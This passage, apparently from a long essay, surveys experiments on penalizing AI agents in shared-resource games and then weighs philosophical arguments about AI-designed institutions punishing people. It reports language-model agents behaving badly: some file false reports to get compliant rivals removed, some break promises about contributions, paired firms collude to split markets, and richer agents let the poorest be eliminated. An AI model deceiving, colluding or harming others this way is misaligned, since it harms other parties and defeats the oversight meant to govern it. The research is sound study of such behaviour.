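Institutions can also penalize AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. Agents run by different companies or individuals may draw on the same computing budget or edit the same files, and each can gain by taking more than its share. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a 2026 position paper by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, calls such shared resources "artificial commons". A platform can respond to overuse by slowing an agent down, cutting its budget, withdrawing one of its permissions or removing it from the platform.

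Sanctions may not deter an AI agent. In most experiments with language models, a penalty changes only the text that the model reads before its next decision. If a model loses 6 tokens, its record of the game shows a lower number, and its response depends on its earlier training. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a penalty lowers the reward and so changes the network itself.

### Choosing a game with sanctions

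Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted the experiment in which most people moved to a public goods game with sanctions. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds and could not talk to each other. The instructions gave the rules but no goal.

| Players | Chose sanctions | Average contribution (out of 20) | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the original experiment | 92.9% (final round) | 18.3 | 1.66 |
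| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium setting | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 0.60 |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the conventional models, and contributions in groups of o1-mini fell towards zero. Choosing sanctions did not guarantee cooperation, since o3-mini at its medium setting always chose them but contributed only about half its tokens.

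Every model rewarded more often than it punished, while people punished more often than they rewarded. This affects earnings because a reward moves one token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four (the punisher spends one and the target loses three). In a single run with o3-mini at its highest setting, agents punished almost as often as they rewarded. They contributed 12.6 tokens on average but earned 37, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

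These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results may not apply to current models. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* cites another 2025 study, by Li and Shirado, in which models with stronger reasoning also cooperated less.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran the game from Herrmann and colleagues' 16-city study on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of fairly small open models. In the human results that Teo uses for comparison, punishment raised the average final-round contribution from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. Among the agents, it lowered contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

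Part of the difference comes from how contributions changed without punishment. People's contributions fell over the ten rounds, so punishment could help by preventing that decline. The agents' contributions stayed flat or rose, ending between 8.0 and 15.6 tokens.

The agents also often punished the wrong targets. At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more were punished more. Revenge doesn't explain this, because being punished in one round barely correlated with punishing in the next. The largest model punished low contributors instead. Teo treats the whole pattern as unsettled. The comparison with people also depends on which group of people is used, since students in Athens and Riyadh contributed slightly less when they could punish.

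### A manager with the power to punish

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave one agent the power to punish. In their game, this manager saw what each of five agents contributed and could spend 10 tokens on punishments and 10 on rewards. Each token changed the target's earnings by three. In some versions, the agents elected the manager every five rounds.

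Grok 3 contributed in 16 percent of cases without a manager and always contributed something with one. But the agents with a manager could also send messages, and those in the comparison groups could not. When the researchers allowed messages without a manager, Grok's rate rose from 4.5 to 95 percent. Qwen Plus never contributed in groups that couldn't send messages, but its rate was 62 percent with messages alone and 56 to 76 percent with a manager. Most of the improvement that the paper credits to enforcement may therefore have come from talking, which was also the best predictor of success in Alsobay and colleagues' experiments with people.

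Groups that mixed five of the six models are a better test because their agents could talk whether or not they had a manager. With an elected manager, agents in every mix contributed something at least 99 percent of the time. Without one, the rate was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in the mixes that included Qwen and only 0.5 points lower in the mix that didn't. Enforcement seems to have helped where a persistent free rider was present.

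Only large differences between setups deserve much weight, because the researchers ran each setup five times and did not estimate the variation. Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed in 96 percent of cases in one experiment and 55.5 percent in another, under what should have been the same conditions.

Penalties for low contributions also didn't stop Qwen from breaking its promises about how much it would contribute. Under a manager, it still broke between 13 and 33 percent of them. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok broke none when everyone could see who was punished and why, and between 2.0 and 4.3 percent when punishment was anonymous and unexplained.

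Voting was a weak check on the manager. In groups where every agent ran the same model, the sitting manager won all 27 elections, and in mixed groups only 4 of 48 elections replaced the manager. The challengers usually split the opposing vote.

### Learning to punish

Agents can also learn punishment by trial and error. In *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2025), groups of five reinforcement-learning agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs. An agent that punished another lost 10 units, and its target lost 3. When agents received 7 units for punishing a defector, they still lost 3 overall, and they learned neither to punish nor to cooperate. When they received 12, they gained 2 overall, and cooperation emerged in every version.

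The researchers compared direct punishment, in which agents punish their own partners, with third-party punishment, in which agents judge pairs they don't belong to. Under direct punishment, agents often punished cooperators early on, and defection remained common for about 350 of the 2,000 training episodes. They then learned to punish rarely, and almost only defectors. Under third-party punishment, agents cooperated sooner and slightly more, but they never entirely stopped punishing cooperators, possibly because defectors became rare before the agents had learned whom to punish.

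Direct punishment produced the higher total reward, but this result depends heavily on the reward values the researchers chose. Punishing a defector reduced the two agents' combined reward by 1 unit, while punishing a cooperator reduced it by 13. The researchers' software also decided who had defected and rewarded the punishers accordingly, so the agents learned to enforce a norm the researchers had defined.

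A search program can find such a norm too. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) used a language model to repeatedly rewrite and test rules for six agents, keeping the versions that scored well. In the public goods game, the search arrived at rules that agents should contribute all 10 tokens and pay to punish anyone who gave less. Other agents wrote their own rules by proposing amendments and voting, and in 30 runs across three settings, none proposed that agents pay to punish each other.

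The researchers conclude that self-governing groups are reluctant to penalize their own members, but one of the voted rules they quote is a 5 percent penalty for low contributions. These agents therefore did propose sanctions, though never costly punishment of one agent by another.

The rules from the search scored better than the voted ones when the multiplier was 1.5, the value used in the search. The researchers then lowered the multiplier to 0.75, so that contributing destroyed value. Because the rules from the search were fixed, they still required full contributions and punished agents that held back, and their score went from best to worst. People in Abbink and colleagues' experiment had a similar problem, but the agents here had no way to repeal the rule.

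### Penalties as weapons

Sanctions also give agents a new way to harm competitors. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated a marketing platform, a chatbot market and a fishery in which agents could report each other for breaking rules. Half the agents were disposed to misbehave, either because they had been trained on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice, or because they had been told to win at all costs.

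When every report led to removal, misbehaving agents filed false reports against their rivals. On the marketing platform and in the chatbot market, agents with the harmful training got compliant agents removed almost as fast as rule-breakers. In the fishery, their reports were mostly accurate, probably because overfishing by others hurt them too.

Checking each report before acting on it helped. The most reliable design also scored each agent on its past reports, and each false report lowered the score by more than the last. An agent that made a false report therefore lost influence but was not removed, which protected agents that made an honest mistake. At its best, this approach halved wrongful removals compared with automatic removal, while catching the same share of rule-breakers.

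The wording of a rule can also make one agent a target. In *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026), three agents with unequal resources had to raise a fixed sum together, and a rule determined what happened if they fell short. Suppose they have 1, 5 and 6 units and need 10. The two richer agents can cover the sum themselves. But if the rule eliminates the poorest agent after a failed round, they can instead keep their money and let that agent be eliminated.

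Under this rule, a poorest agent was eliminated in 30 to 87 percent of games, depending on the model. With GPT-5.1, this happened in 81 percent of games when the rule's text named who would bear the loss and in 22 percent when it didn't, although the payoffs were identical. In repeated games, hiding the target reduced eliminations only briefly, because agents could infer the rule from who was eliminated.

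No rule was safest for every model. Eliminating the richest agent was the safest of five rules for Gemini 3 Pro and the least safe for four of the other six models.

### Evaluating the model within its institution

Chen's results support the position paper's main proposal, which is to evaluate the "model-in-institution". A developer would test a model together with the rules, the other agents and the method of enforcement, because models that behave well individually can still cause harm as a group. The paper proposes varying all of these, along with the task, the shared resource and the ways of repairing cooperation.

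The paper also distinguishes sanctions from the institutional functions that make them interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible. Suppose a company's software sanctions an agent by cutting off its access to a database after too many queries. The sanction is interpretable if the agent or its operator can tell which queries caused it, and legitimate if someone with authority over the database adopted the limit. It is proportional if a small excess doesn't lead to a permanent ban, and reversible if the agent can regain access.

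An experiment on collusion shows why these functions might matter. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models run competing firms, which often divided the market between them. Without any governance, severe collusion occurred in 50 percent of runs, and a written ban made no reliable difference. The rate fell to 5.6 percent when the researchers published a schedule of sanctions with ways to regain good standing, enforced it and kept a permanent log.

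The researchers tested these measures together, so it is unclear how much the penalties would have achieved alone. The companion framework paper, also called *Institutional AI* (2026), focuses mainly on incentives. It treats a sanction as a change in payoffs that makes compliance an agent's best choice whatever its internal preferences. This assumes that agents respond to payoffs, which Teo's agents mostly didn't. Törnberg's *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes running matched populations of agents under different institutions, which could help separate the effects.

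### Simulated agents as stand-ins for people

A penalty tuned on language models may fail on people, although testing it on models first is cheap and keeps participants from losing money to a bad rule. The conventional models in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment almost never gave 5 tokens or fewer, so a harsh penalty for giving that little would have looked harmless because hardly any agent incurred it. Teo's agents didn't retaliate, so a trial on them would not reveal the anger that a penalty can provoke. A designer who relied on those agents might also reject a sanction that would have stopped people's contributions from falling.

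Making the agents' choices more random doesn't solve this. Teo found that randomness spreads a model's choices around one habit, whereas human groups contain people who reason differently. Mixing models and settings brought the spread of answers in a guessing game close to that of human players, but a similar spread doesn't mean the agents will react to a penalty as people do. Koster and colleagues' virtual players are better substitutes for people, but they didn't replace testing with humans.

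Seyedin and colleagues suggest that their findings may carry over to teams of humans and AI systems, because telling agents that the other players were human changed little. This is evidence of how the agents treat people, but it doesn't show how people would react to being punished.

### Who bears the loss

If an AI agent has no interests of its own, a penalty can't wrong it, but agents usually work for someone the penalty can harm. Suppose a customer's AI travel agent loses its booking permission because a rival filed a false report, and the customer misses a cheap fare. The customer bears the loss without having broken any rule. According to the position paper's poster, humans should have a say in the values of agent institutions as long as they bear the consequences.

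Srinivasan (2026) defends the principle that people cannot escape responsibility by pointing to an AI system's autonomy, but notes that even perfect logs are not enough if nobody can connect an agent to the party responsible for it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* recommends registries of models and standard identifiers for agents. If agents can't be traced to the responsible party, an operator could restart a banned agent under a new name, while a customer who had relied on it in good faith would lose access to their bookings.

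A sanction that limits how many requests an agent can make may be enough to protect a shared service, and it would usually harm the agent's user less than freezing the money in the agent's account.

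## May an institution designed by an AI punish? The arguments

Penalties on people need a stronger justification than limits on software, because people can be wronged. Supporters of letting AI-designed institutions impose such penalties usually appeal to welfare, consent, or the idea that it doesn't matter who wrote a rule. Critics reply that only a community can condemn, that nobody will be accountable for mistakes, and that people may be used as a means to meet a target or be victimized by a majority. Designing, enacting and applying a rule are separate acts, and most of these arguments apply to only one or two of them.

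### Making the group better off

The argument from welfare is the simplest:

1. Some sanctions leave a group better off than it would be without them.
2. Optimization can find better sanctions than people would write themselves.
3. A group may impose whichever sanction leaves it best off.
4. So a group may impose a sanction that an AI system found by optimization.

Experiments support the claim that sanctions sometimes help, although sanctions also make some groups poorer. Some evidence supports optimization too. In the 2025 pool game, players kept far more under the planner than under any of three simple rules. But those rules all came from one family, so the planner might not beat a rule that experienced people had written for the purpose.

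The main difficulty is the claim that a group may impose whichever sanction leaves it best off. Suppose a group's ten members each earn 100 coins a month, and a program learns to fine people quickly, on weak evidence, because this frightens the others into contributing more. One month the program fines an innocent member 50 coins, and the other nine gain 10 each. The group is 40 coins richer, so by this standard the fine was permissible.

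The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* contrasts consequentialists, who judge punishment by its results, with retributivists, who think punishment must be deserved. Retributivists would reject the fine whatever its effects. Consequentialists can also object to it, on the grounds that people would eventually find out about such fines and stop trusting the group. They may be right, but their objection protects the innocent member only if the planner predicts that loss of trust, and a planner trained on short games would miss harm that appears years later.

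Some philosophers combine the two views. They argue that a group could choose the sanction that leaves it best off, provided the sanction falls only on people who did what the rule penalizes and could have known about the rule. This condition makes the welfare argument much more convincing. But the pool planner would not always meet the condition, since it excluded some players just after they had made sizable returns.

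A related objection is that optimization uses people:

1. It is wrong to treat a person merely as a means to other people's ends.
2. A planner's penalties exist because they raised its score.
3. Imposing a penalty for that reason treats the penalized person merely as a means.
4. So it is wrong to impose a planner's penalties.

Guenther, in *Criminal Law Crime and Punishment*, describes a similar criticism that governments that use criminal law as a political tool treat an offender as an object of prevention instead of an autonomous moral person.

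A planner probably has no attitude towards anyone, so the complaint that people are treated merely as a means has to be about those who put it in charge. Even then, the complaint is too broad. Speeding fines exist largely to protect other people, but they don't treat drivers merely as a means, because drivers know the limit and can avoid the fine by obeying it. A village can also set stricter water quotas in a drought, which penalizes the same consumption more heavily for everyone's sake.

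A published rule that people can follow therefore answers most of this objection. The objection is stronger against the rule in the pool game, where the planner treated players more harshly when the pool was low and nobody had told them it would. The stakes there were small and the players had volunteered, but neither would be true of a farmer who depended on the water.

### Voting for the penalty

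If the members of a group voted for a penalty, it may seem that they have no complaint:

1. People who vote for a rule consent to the penalties in it.
2. The members of the group voted for the AI-designed rule.
3. Imposing a penalty on someone who consented to it does not wrong that person.
4. So imposing the rule's penalties on the members does not wrong them.

A vote expresses consent only if the voter knows roughly what the rule does. The players in the 2022 experiment had played under the rule for ten rounds, which may have taught them more than reading a page of legal text would. They also rated it as more transparent and predictable than equal division, even though equal division is about as simple as a rule can be. Koster and colleagues concede that this rating looks odd. It suggests that a rule can feel predictable to people who couldn't state it, perhaps because they never gave so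 little that they were penalized.

Many players also voted against the learned rule. In the closest contest, 45.5 percent preferred the alternative. A lottery decided which rule returned, and it could overrule more people than a majority vote would. If three of four players chose the learned rule, the lottery had a three-in-four chance of overruling the lone dissenter and a one-in-four chance of overruling the other three. On average, it would overrule 1.5 players, compared with one under a majority vote. But it also gave the dissenter some chance of getting the rule they wanted.

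A defender of consent can reply that the losers agreed to the vote, even if they disliked the result. The players had volunteered for the study and knew before they met either referee that they would choose between the two. This is a good reply for a tennis club, where a member who dislikes the fines can join another, but it is much weaker for a farmer who can leave an irrigation association only by selling the farm.

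Votes can also be part of the problem:

1. A planner rewarded for votes can gain by shifting burdens onto a minority.
2. Being outnumbered is not a good reason for having to bear a burden.
3. So votes do not justify a penalty that won them by burdening a minority.

The planner trained on rational players favoured the majority by paying out mainly to the three poorer players. This failed because the richest player could stop contributing, but many minorities have nothing to withhold. For example, ten households might share a water pump under a rule that fines anyone who returns it after six o'clock. The rule names nobody and is the same for everyone, but the household at the far end of the canal always gets the pump last and always returns it late. The other nine share the fines and vote every year to keep the rule.

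The 2022 planner could not use players' numbers, but its inputs included how many coins each player started with. In the unequal games only one player started with 10, so the planner could still single that player out.

Koster and colleagues suggest that designers could combine votes with "hard or soft constraints" that protect particular groups. In the earlier example, taking coins from the richest player raised a rule's expected votes from 2 to about 2.9. If a soft constraint subtracted half a vote from the score, taking the coins would still raise the planner's score, whereas a hard constraint would forbid it regardless of the votes gained.

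Human majorities burden minorities too, and the usual remedy is a bill of rights rather than a ban on making rules. This is a strong argument against forbidding AI design altogether. But an optimizer can test thousands of policies on a model of the voters, so it may find policies that exploit a minority in ways no committee would have noticed. A group should therefore decide what majorities may not do before it trains a planner on votes.

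### One rule in three villages

Another argument for permission is that a rule's origin is irrelevant:

1. Whether a group may impose a rule depends on what the rule requires and how it treats people.
2. An AI system can produce a rule with exactly the same content as one that people wrote.
3. So if the group may impose the rule when people wrote it, it may also impose it when an AI system produced it.

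Three hypothetical villages each have a water tank and adopt the same rule. A member who does less than half of their assigned hours of canal cleaning gets no water from the tank the following month.

In Ashby, a committee drafts the rule, explains that the tank can't fill if the canal is blocked, and wins a vote of the members. In Brook, an optimizer produces a neural network. An engineer works out what the network does and writes it down in a sentence, which the members read, argue about and adopt. The members of Crane vote for an identical network because a trial went well, but nobody there can tell what rule it contains.

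Ashby and Brook end up in nearly the same position. Ashby's committee had reasons for choosing half instead of a third, while Brook's optimizer had only a score. But the people of Brook can look for reasons before they vote, and reject the rule if they find none. A rule's origin doesn't make a good rule unjust, but it can be a reason to check the rule more carefully, for example if the optimizer belonged to a company that sells bottled water.

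The legal scholars Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel argue that identical laws can differ in meaning depending on which institution makes them. *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?* (Volokh, 2026), a review of their book *Reclaiming the Public*, gives their example of free speech. If only a statute protects free speech, the right matters because the majority thinks it does, whereas a constitution treats it as important whatever people think. This point about who enacts a rule is plausible, but it doesn't distinguish Ashby from Brook, because the members enacted the rule in both villages.

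Crane is different, even though its members lose exactly the same amount of water for the same conduct. A member who has done 9 of their 20 hours doesn't know that one more hour would save next month's water. If the network made a mistake, the members would have no rule to check it against. They also can't know that their network matches Ashby's rule, so they took a risk when they voted and were lucky that it turned out well.

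Members could try to learn the rule by watching the monthly results, but this would be slow. Suppose the network might use the hours a member worked this month and last month, each a whole number from 0 to 20, and ten possible water levels. That makes 4,410 combinations (21 × 21 × 10). If Crane has 40 members, they produce 480 monthly results in a year, which cover at most 11 percent of the combinations.

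The argument from origin therefore works for Brook, but it can't justify what Crane did, because Crane's members don't know what they enacted. That problem would be just as serious if a person had written the rule in a secret code.

### Who may condemn

The objection from authority concerns punishment in the narrow sense:

1. Punishment condemns a wrongdoer on behalf of a community.
2. Only a body that answers to the community can condemn on its behalf.
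3. An AI system is not such a body.
4. So an AI system may not punish.

In the philosopher Antony Duff's well-known account of punishment as communication, the state punishes people to express moral disapproval and to invite them to repent and reform (Duus-Otterstrom and Kelly, 2025, *Injustice and the Right to Punish*). To do this, it needs the standing to call them to account, which a deeply unjust state may lose. Duff (2024) adds that a community can call victims of serious social injustice to account only if it is ready to answer to them for that injustice. A program can't answer for how a community has treated someone, so on this view it can't take the community's place.

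In *The Case Against Privatization* (2012), Dorfman and Harel argue that it matters who carries out a punishment, because a private prison company may do exactly what the state ordered without its actions becoming the state's own. In that case the prisoner loses the same years, but the punishment does not express the state's condemnation. In *Reclaiming the Public*, they argue that officials speak for the public only if they belong to a shared practice of working out what the public interest requires and if politicians can step in to guide that practice.

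"Why Not Artificial Intelligence?" (2024), a chapter of the same book, extends the argument to algorithms. Dorfman and Harel hold that public decisions must be transparent and open to participation and challenge. They argue that AI algorithms often fail these tests for structural reasons, not just because today's systems are immature.

Ryu and Sewell (2025), in *Punishing to Send a Message*, accept that condemnation is what justifies punishment, and they treat the expression of a fitting message as an alternative to both welfare and desert. But Volokh, who prefers to judge institutions by their results, notes that many economists of law see punishment simply as a way to encourage good behaviour, so for them the choice between public and private enforcers is a matter of convenience. The authority objection also doesn't apply to learned sanctions that condemn nobody, such as a smaller share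 of a fund.

Volokh also doubts that officials can speak in everyone's name, because people disagree too much. He compares an official to someone who tries hard to buy the present you would have chosen, but who is still making their own choice and may get it wrong. Moreover, Dorfman and Harel don't reject all juries and independent agencies as illegitimate, even though these bodies make decisions without guidance from politicians. They would need to explain why a jury can speak for the public when a closely supervised program can't.

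In 2009, Israel's Supreme Court struck down a law allowing private prisons. It held that a profit motive behind imprisonment violates prisoners' rights even if the company treats them just as the state would. Volokh objects that the court assumed public bodies serve the public and companies serve only themselves, without checking either assumption. He argues that governments can instead write public standards of accountability into a company's contract. A town could similarly require the operator of an automated penalty system to publish its rules and hear complaints.

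According to Jotwell, the legal philosopher John Gardner warned against settling this dispute with a "conceptual stop", which resembles Hart's "definitional stop". Even if, by definition, an AI system can't punish, the villagers still need to know whether it may cut off their water.

The best reply to the authority objection is to leave condemnation to people. Brook's members understand their rule and can condemn neighbours who don't do their share, even if a program adds up the hours. Crane's members can't, because they don't know which conduct they would be condemning. Harel, in *Outsourcing Violence?*, would probably still object to automated enforcement in Brook, since he thinks the state must keep the power both to decide on sanctions and to carry them out. But his argument doesn't rule out letting an AI system draft the rule.

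### Who answers for a wrongful penalty

If a program cuts off the wrong person's water, it may be unclear whom to hold responsible:

1. A group may impose penalties only if somebody answers for the wrongful ones.
2. An AI system cannot answer for anything.
3. The people behind the system did not choose or foresee the particular penalty, so they cannot answer for it either.
4. So a group may not let an AI system impose penalties.

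The classic version of this argument is about weapons. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, quotes Robert Sparrow's argument that holding an officer responsible for an autonomous weapon sometimes means blaming them for things they could not control.

Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, separates compensation from blame. Gaps in compensation are fairly easy to fill, because the law can make an owner pay without proof of fault, or an insurance fund can pay. A farmer who loses a crop through a wrongful exclusion could recover its value this way.

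Blame is harder to assign. On the retributive view, people deserve blame only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent. Danaher doubts that machines have the mental capacities this requires. Their developers may not have foreseen what the machine would learn to do, and any blame they deserve may be slight and spread across a large team. But people who suffer harm usually want somebody to punish, and Danaher calls this mismatch a *retribution gap*. Money may not satisfy them. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, many people wanted individual bankers punished as well as their banks.

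Danaher warns that people may look for scapegoats, or lose faith in the law and take revenge themselves. He also sees an opportunity for opponents of retribution, who could argue for preventing harm instead of finding someone to blame. He doesn't conclude that we should ban autonomous machines.

One way to fill the gap is to borrow command responsibility from the military and make senior managers answer for what their machines do. If lawmakers announce this rule in advance, managers have a reason to be careful and can't claim to be surprised. But Danaher describes how command responsibility can go too far. The United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for his troops' war crimes, although communications had broken down and he was allegedly unaware of the crimes. Strict liability could also discourage useful inventions, and it may be hard to impose on loose networks of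 developers with nobody in charge.

These difficulties are less serious for learned sanctions than for robots, because a planner's purpose includes taking things away from people, whereas a self-driving car isn't supposed to injure anyone. Crane's leaders couldn't foresee which member would wrongly lose water, but they knew that the network would cut people off for reasons nobody could check, so they can fairly answer for using it. Danaher rejects the idea that building a powerful autonomous machine is always reckless, but putting an unreadable one in charge of penalties is a much more specific choice.

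People might nevertheless let such leaders off lightly. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) tested this in *Hiding Behind Machines* with 149 participants at a German university. Each solved ten logic puzzles, then chose whether to use their own answers to determine another participant's payment or to delegate the task. Some could delegate to a person and others to an algorithm with the same error rate. The participants whose payments depended on these choices could add or subtract up to 40 units (€4).

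| Average reward after a wrong answer | Used own answer | Delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Could delegate to a person | 7.3 | 8.3 |
| Could delegate to an algorithm | 8.5 | 13.0 |

After a failure, delegating to an algorithm earned people significantly more than relying on themselves, but delegating to a person did not. Participants didn't seem to expect this, since they delegated to algorithms only slightly more often than to people (56 percent compared with 46 percent, a difference that could easily be chance).

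But the evidence for blame avoidance is weak. People were rewarded on average even after failure in every case, so delegating to the machine increased their bonus more than it spared them punishment. The analysis compared delegating to a person with not delegating, and delegating to an algorithm with not delegating, but it didn't directly test whether the advantage was larger for algorithms. The task also involved solving puzzles rather than penalizing anyone.

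Other research is mixed. Feier and colleagues cite studies in which people who supervised an AI system received less blame than people working only with other humans. They also cite an experiment by Strobel and Kirchkamp that found no significant difference in how responsible people felt. Other researchers worry that humans will take the blame for machines they can't control. People can also direct their anger at others who had nothing to do with the harm. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, some residents attacked other self-driving cars and harassed their passengers.

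A group can meet much of the responsibility objection by naming someone in advance who must explain each penalty, correct mistakes and arrange compensation. That person doesn't have to deserve blame for every error, but they need the power to reverse a penalty and enough information to know when they should, which nobody in Crane has.

### Four positions

Dorfman and Harel come closest to the view that AI-designed institutions should never punish, at least where punishment is supposed to express the public's condemnation. Supporters of a complete ban have to accept that some groups will give up beneficial rules that their members understand and want. They also have to explain what is wrong with Brook. Dorfman and Harel's own tests don't settle that case, because Brook's members read the rule, took part in adopting it and can challenge it.

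Koster and colleagues favour *design only*. They want human policymakers to decide whether any rule an AI system proposes is safe, workable, fair and effective. But policymakers can judge only what they understand, so supporters of this view may have to give up a high-scoring rule if nobody can put it into words. They must also accept that the people who apply the rule may favour their friends or treat similar cases differently. In the 2022 experiment, the program went beyond design and also made the payouts, though only small sums were at stake.

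Others would allow *application under safeguards*. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues take roughly this view of sanctions on AI agents, which they want to be interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible. Volokh's argument about private contractors suggests a similar approach to sanctions on people, although his review is about privatization. The weakness is that safeguards take time and money and can become a formality, like an appeal that never succeeds. Supporters also have to concede that checking a program, however thoroughly, does not make it part of the community that condemns wrongdoing.

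The last position is *parity*, which holds AI systems to the same standard as existing human institutions. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* explains that the legal scholar Vincent Chiao defends a version of parity for criminal sentencing by comparing computers with real courts instead of an ideal that no court meets. Real courts have plenty of room to improve, since research described in Leiden Law Blog's *Would you rather be sentenced by a human or a machine?* found that sentences varied from judge to judge, and even with how hungry a judge was.

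But *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* replies that nobody can recognize an improvement without some idea of what a good decision is, and proposes comparing the legitimacy of human and machine decisions. In *Artificial intelligence at sentencing*, the philosopher Jesper Ryberg argues that ethical theory does not yet provide an adequate standard for such comparisons. For example, a program might match judges' average sentence while giving the wrong sentence in most individual cases.

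Supporters of parity must also compare whole institutions, including how they correct mistakes. The Nation (2026) objects that companies can keep an AI judge's workings secret and change them without telling anyone, which leaves a defendant with little to argue against on appeal. If 5 of 100 human judges are too harsh, most defendants never face one, but a single program used in every court would repeat its mistake everywhere. Using one program could also make the mistake easier to find and fix, if outsiders can inspect the program.

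Design only is the safest of these positions when a penalty carries blame or could ruin someone. For smaller losses without blame, the arguments also support automated application, as long as people have read and enacted the rule and somebody can reverse mistakes. Brook could reasonably let a program measure out the water each month, but if a member seems to have lied about their hours, the neighbours should make the accusation.

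## Proportionality: how severe a learned penalty may be

If Brook's members let a program measure out the water, they still have to decide how much a neighbour can lose. Their rule cuts off a month's water for anyone who does less than half of their canal cleaning. Someone who does 9 of their 20 hours loses as much as someone who does none, while someone who does 10 loses nothing. A member might object that a month without water is too harsh for anyone, or that the rule gives the same penalty to neighbours who did very different amounts of work.

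### Ranking penalties and limiting them

The penal theorist Andrew von Hirsch, in *Proportionality, Censure, and the Principles of Sentencing*, separates these complaints. *Ordinal proportionality* requires similar penalties for similar conduct and heavier penalties for worse conduct. *Cardinal proportionality* limits the absolute severity of penalties according to the gravity of the conduct. *Commensurability and Crime Prevention* adds that the gaps between penalties should also reflect differences in gravity. Brook's rule fails this requirement because a single hour of cleaning can make the difference between a full supply and none.

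Proportionality requires more than ranking crimes by seriousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Retributive Justice* describes one scale that runs from a $1 fine to a $100 fine and another from 40 to 60 years in prison. Both could rank every crime correctly, but the first would punish murder with a $100 fine and the second would punish littering with 40 years in prison.

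Von Hirsch bases ordinal proportionality on blame. A heavier punishment conveys more blame, so it is unfair to punish one of two equally blameworthy people more heavily, even if that person is more likely to reoffend. The absolute limit is harder to set. Von Hirsch concedes that we can't determine from desert whether a robber should get two years or three, because the amount of blame a penalty expresses is partly a convention. He still argues for moderate penalties, because the law appeals less to people's sense of right and wrong as its threats become harsher.

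Other philosophers dispute much of this. Brooks (2025), in *A Critique of Von Hirsch's Censure Theory*, doubts that the theory can guide sentencing without significant changes. Berman (2020) argues that philosophers agree about proportionality only on the surface. They differ over what makes an offence serious, whether a penalty can be disproportionately lenient, and whether absolute judgments are possible at all. So a designer can't copy a finished scale of penalties from philosophy into a planner.

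Even the ordinal requirement can expose a problem in a learned rule. In the 2022 game with 10 coins each, every coin a player withholds reduces the other three players' combined payout by 1.2 coins under equal division. Suppose the others give everything, and the learned rule pays nothing to anyone who gives less than half.

| Player gives | Harm to the others | Loss compared with an equal share |
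|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 13.6 |

The player who did less harm loses more. Von Hirsch would also consider culpability, such as whether someone acted on purpose, but the 2022 planner had no information about why a player gave little.

### The four-step legal test

Von Hirsch's argument depends on blame, so it doesn't directly cover sanctions that express none. Courts use a different idea of proportionality for measures that interfere with people's rights, whether or not they are punishments. The UK Supreme Court's *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025) sets out four questions:

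1. Legitimate aim: is the aim important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
2. Suitability: is there a rational connection between the measure and the aim?
3. Necessity: could a less intrusive measure have done the job?
4. Balance: does the measure strike a fair balance between the person's rights and the interests of the community?

Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court’s judgment in Shvidler* (2025) quotes a fuller version of the third question, under which a milder measure counts only if it wouldn't compromise the aim.

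The case concerned Eugene Shvidler, a businessman whose assets the British government froze after Russia invaded Ukraine. The court considered what the freeze could achieve and how much it would harm him, and a majority upheld it. The court could not ask whether the freeze matched the gravity of an offence, because the sanctions law doesn't require any allegation of wrongdoing. The test therefore suits learned sanctions imposed without blaming anyone.

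In Brook, a clear canal is an important aim, and the threat of losing water probably makes people clean it. But a small charge might pay someone else to work the missed hours, which would make cutting off the water unnecessary. If nothing milder works, the members still have to weigh a neighbour's lost crop against a few hours of uncleared silt.

Training normally maximizes a score, which is a poor way to find out whether a penalty is harsher than necessary. Developers could instead choose a score that is good enough and search for the mildest rule that reaches it. They should also record their reasons early, because a learned penalty has no reasons behind it until people supply them, and the UK Supreme Court notes that judges may look more closely at reasons a decision-maker thought of only afterwards.

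### The fine that deterrence theory recommends

Economists usually start from the choice of someone who is tempted to break a rule. Suppose that breaking it does harm *h* to others, and that inspectors catch offenders with probability *p*. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about average gains and losses, will break the rule if their gain is larger than the expected fine, which is *p* times the fine *f*. If the expected fine equals the harm, people break the rule only when they gain more than others lose. The best fine is therefore

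$$f = \frac{h}{p}$$

If the harm is 10 and inspectors catch one offender in ten, the fine should be 100, which is the harm divided by the chance of being caught. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, trace this formula to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and credit the economist Gary Becker with emphasizing it in modern times.

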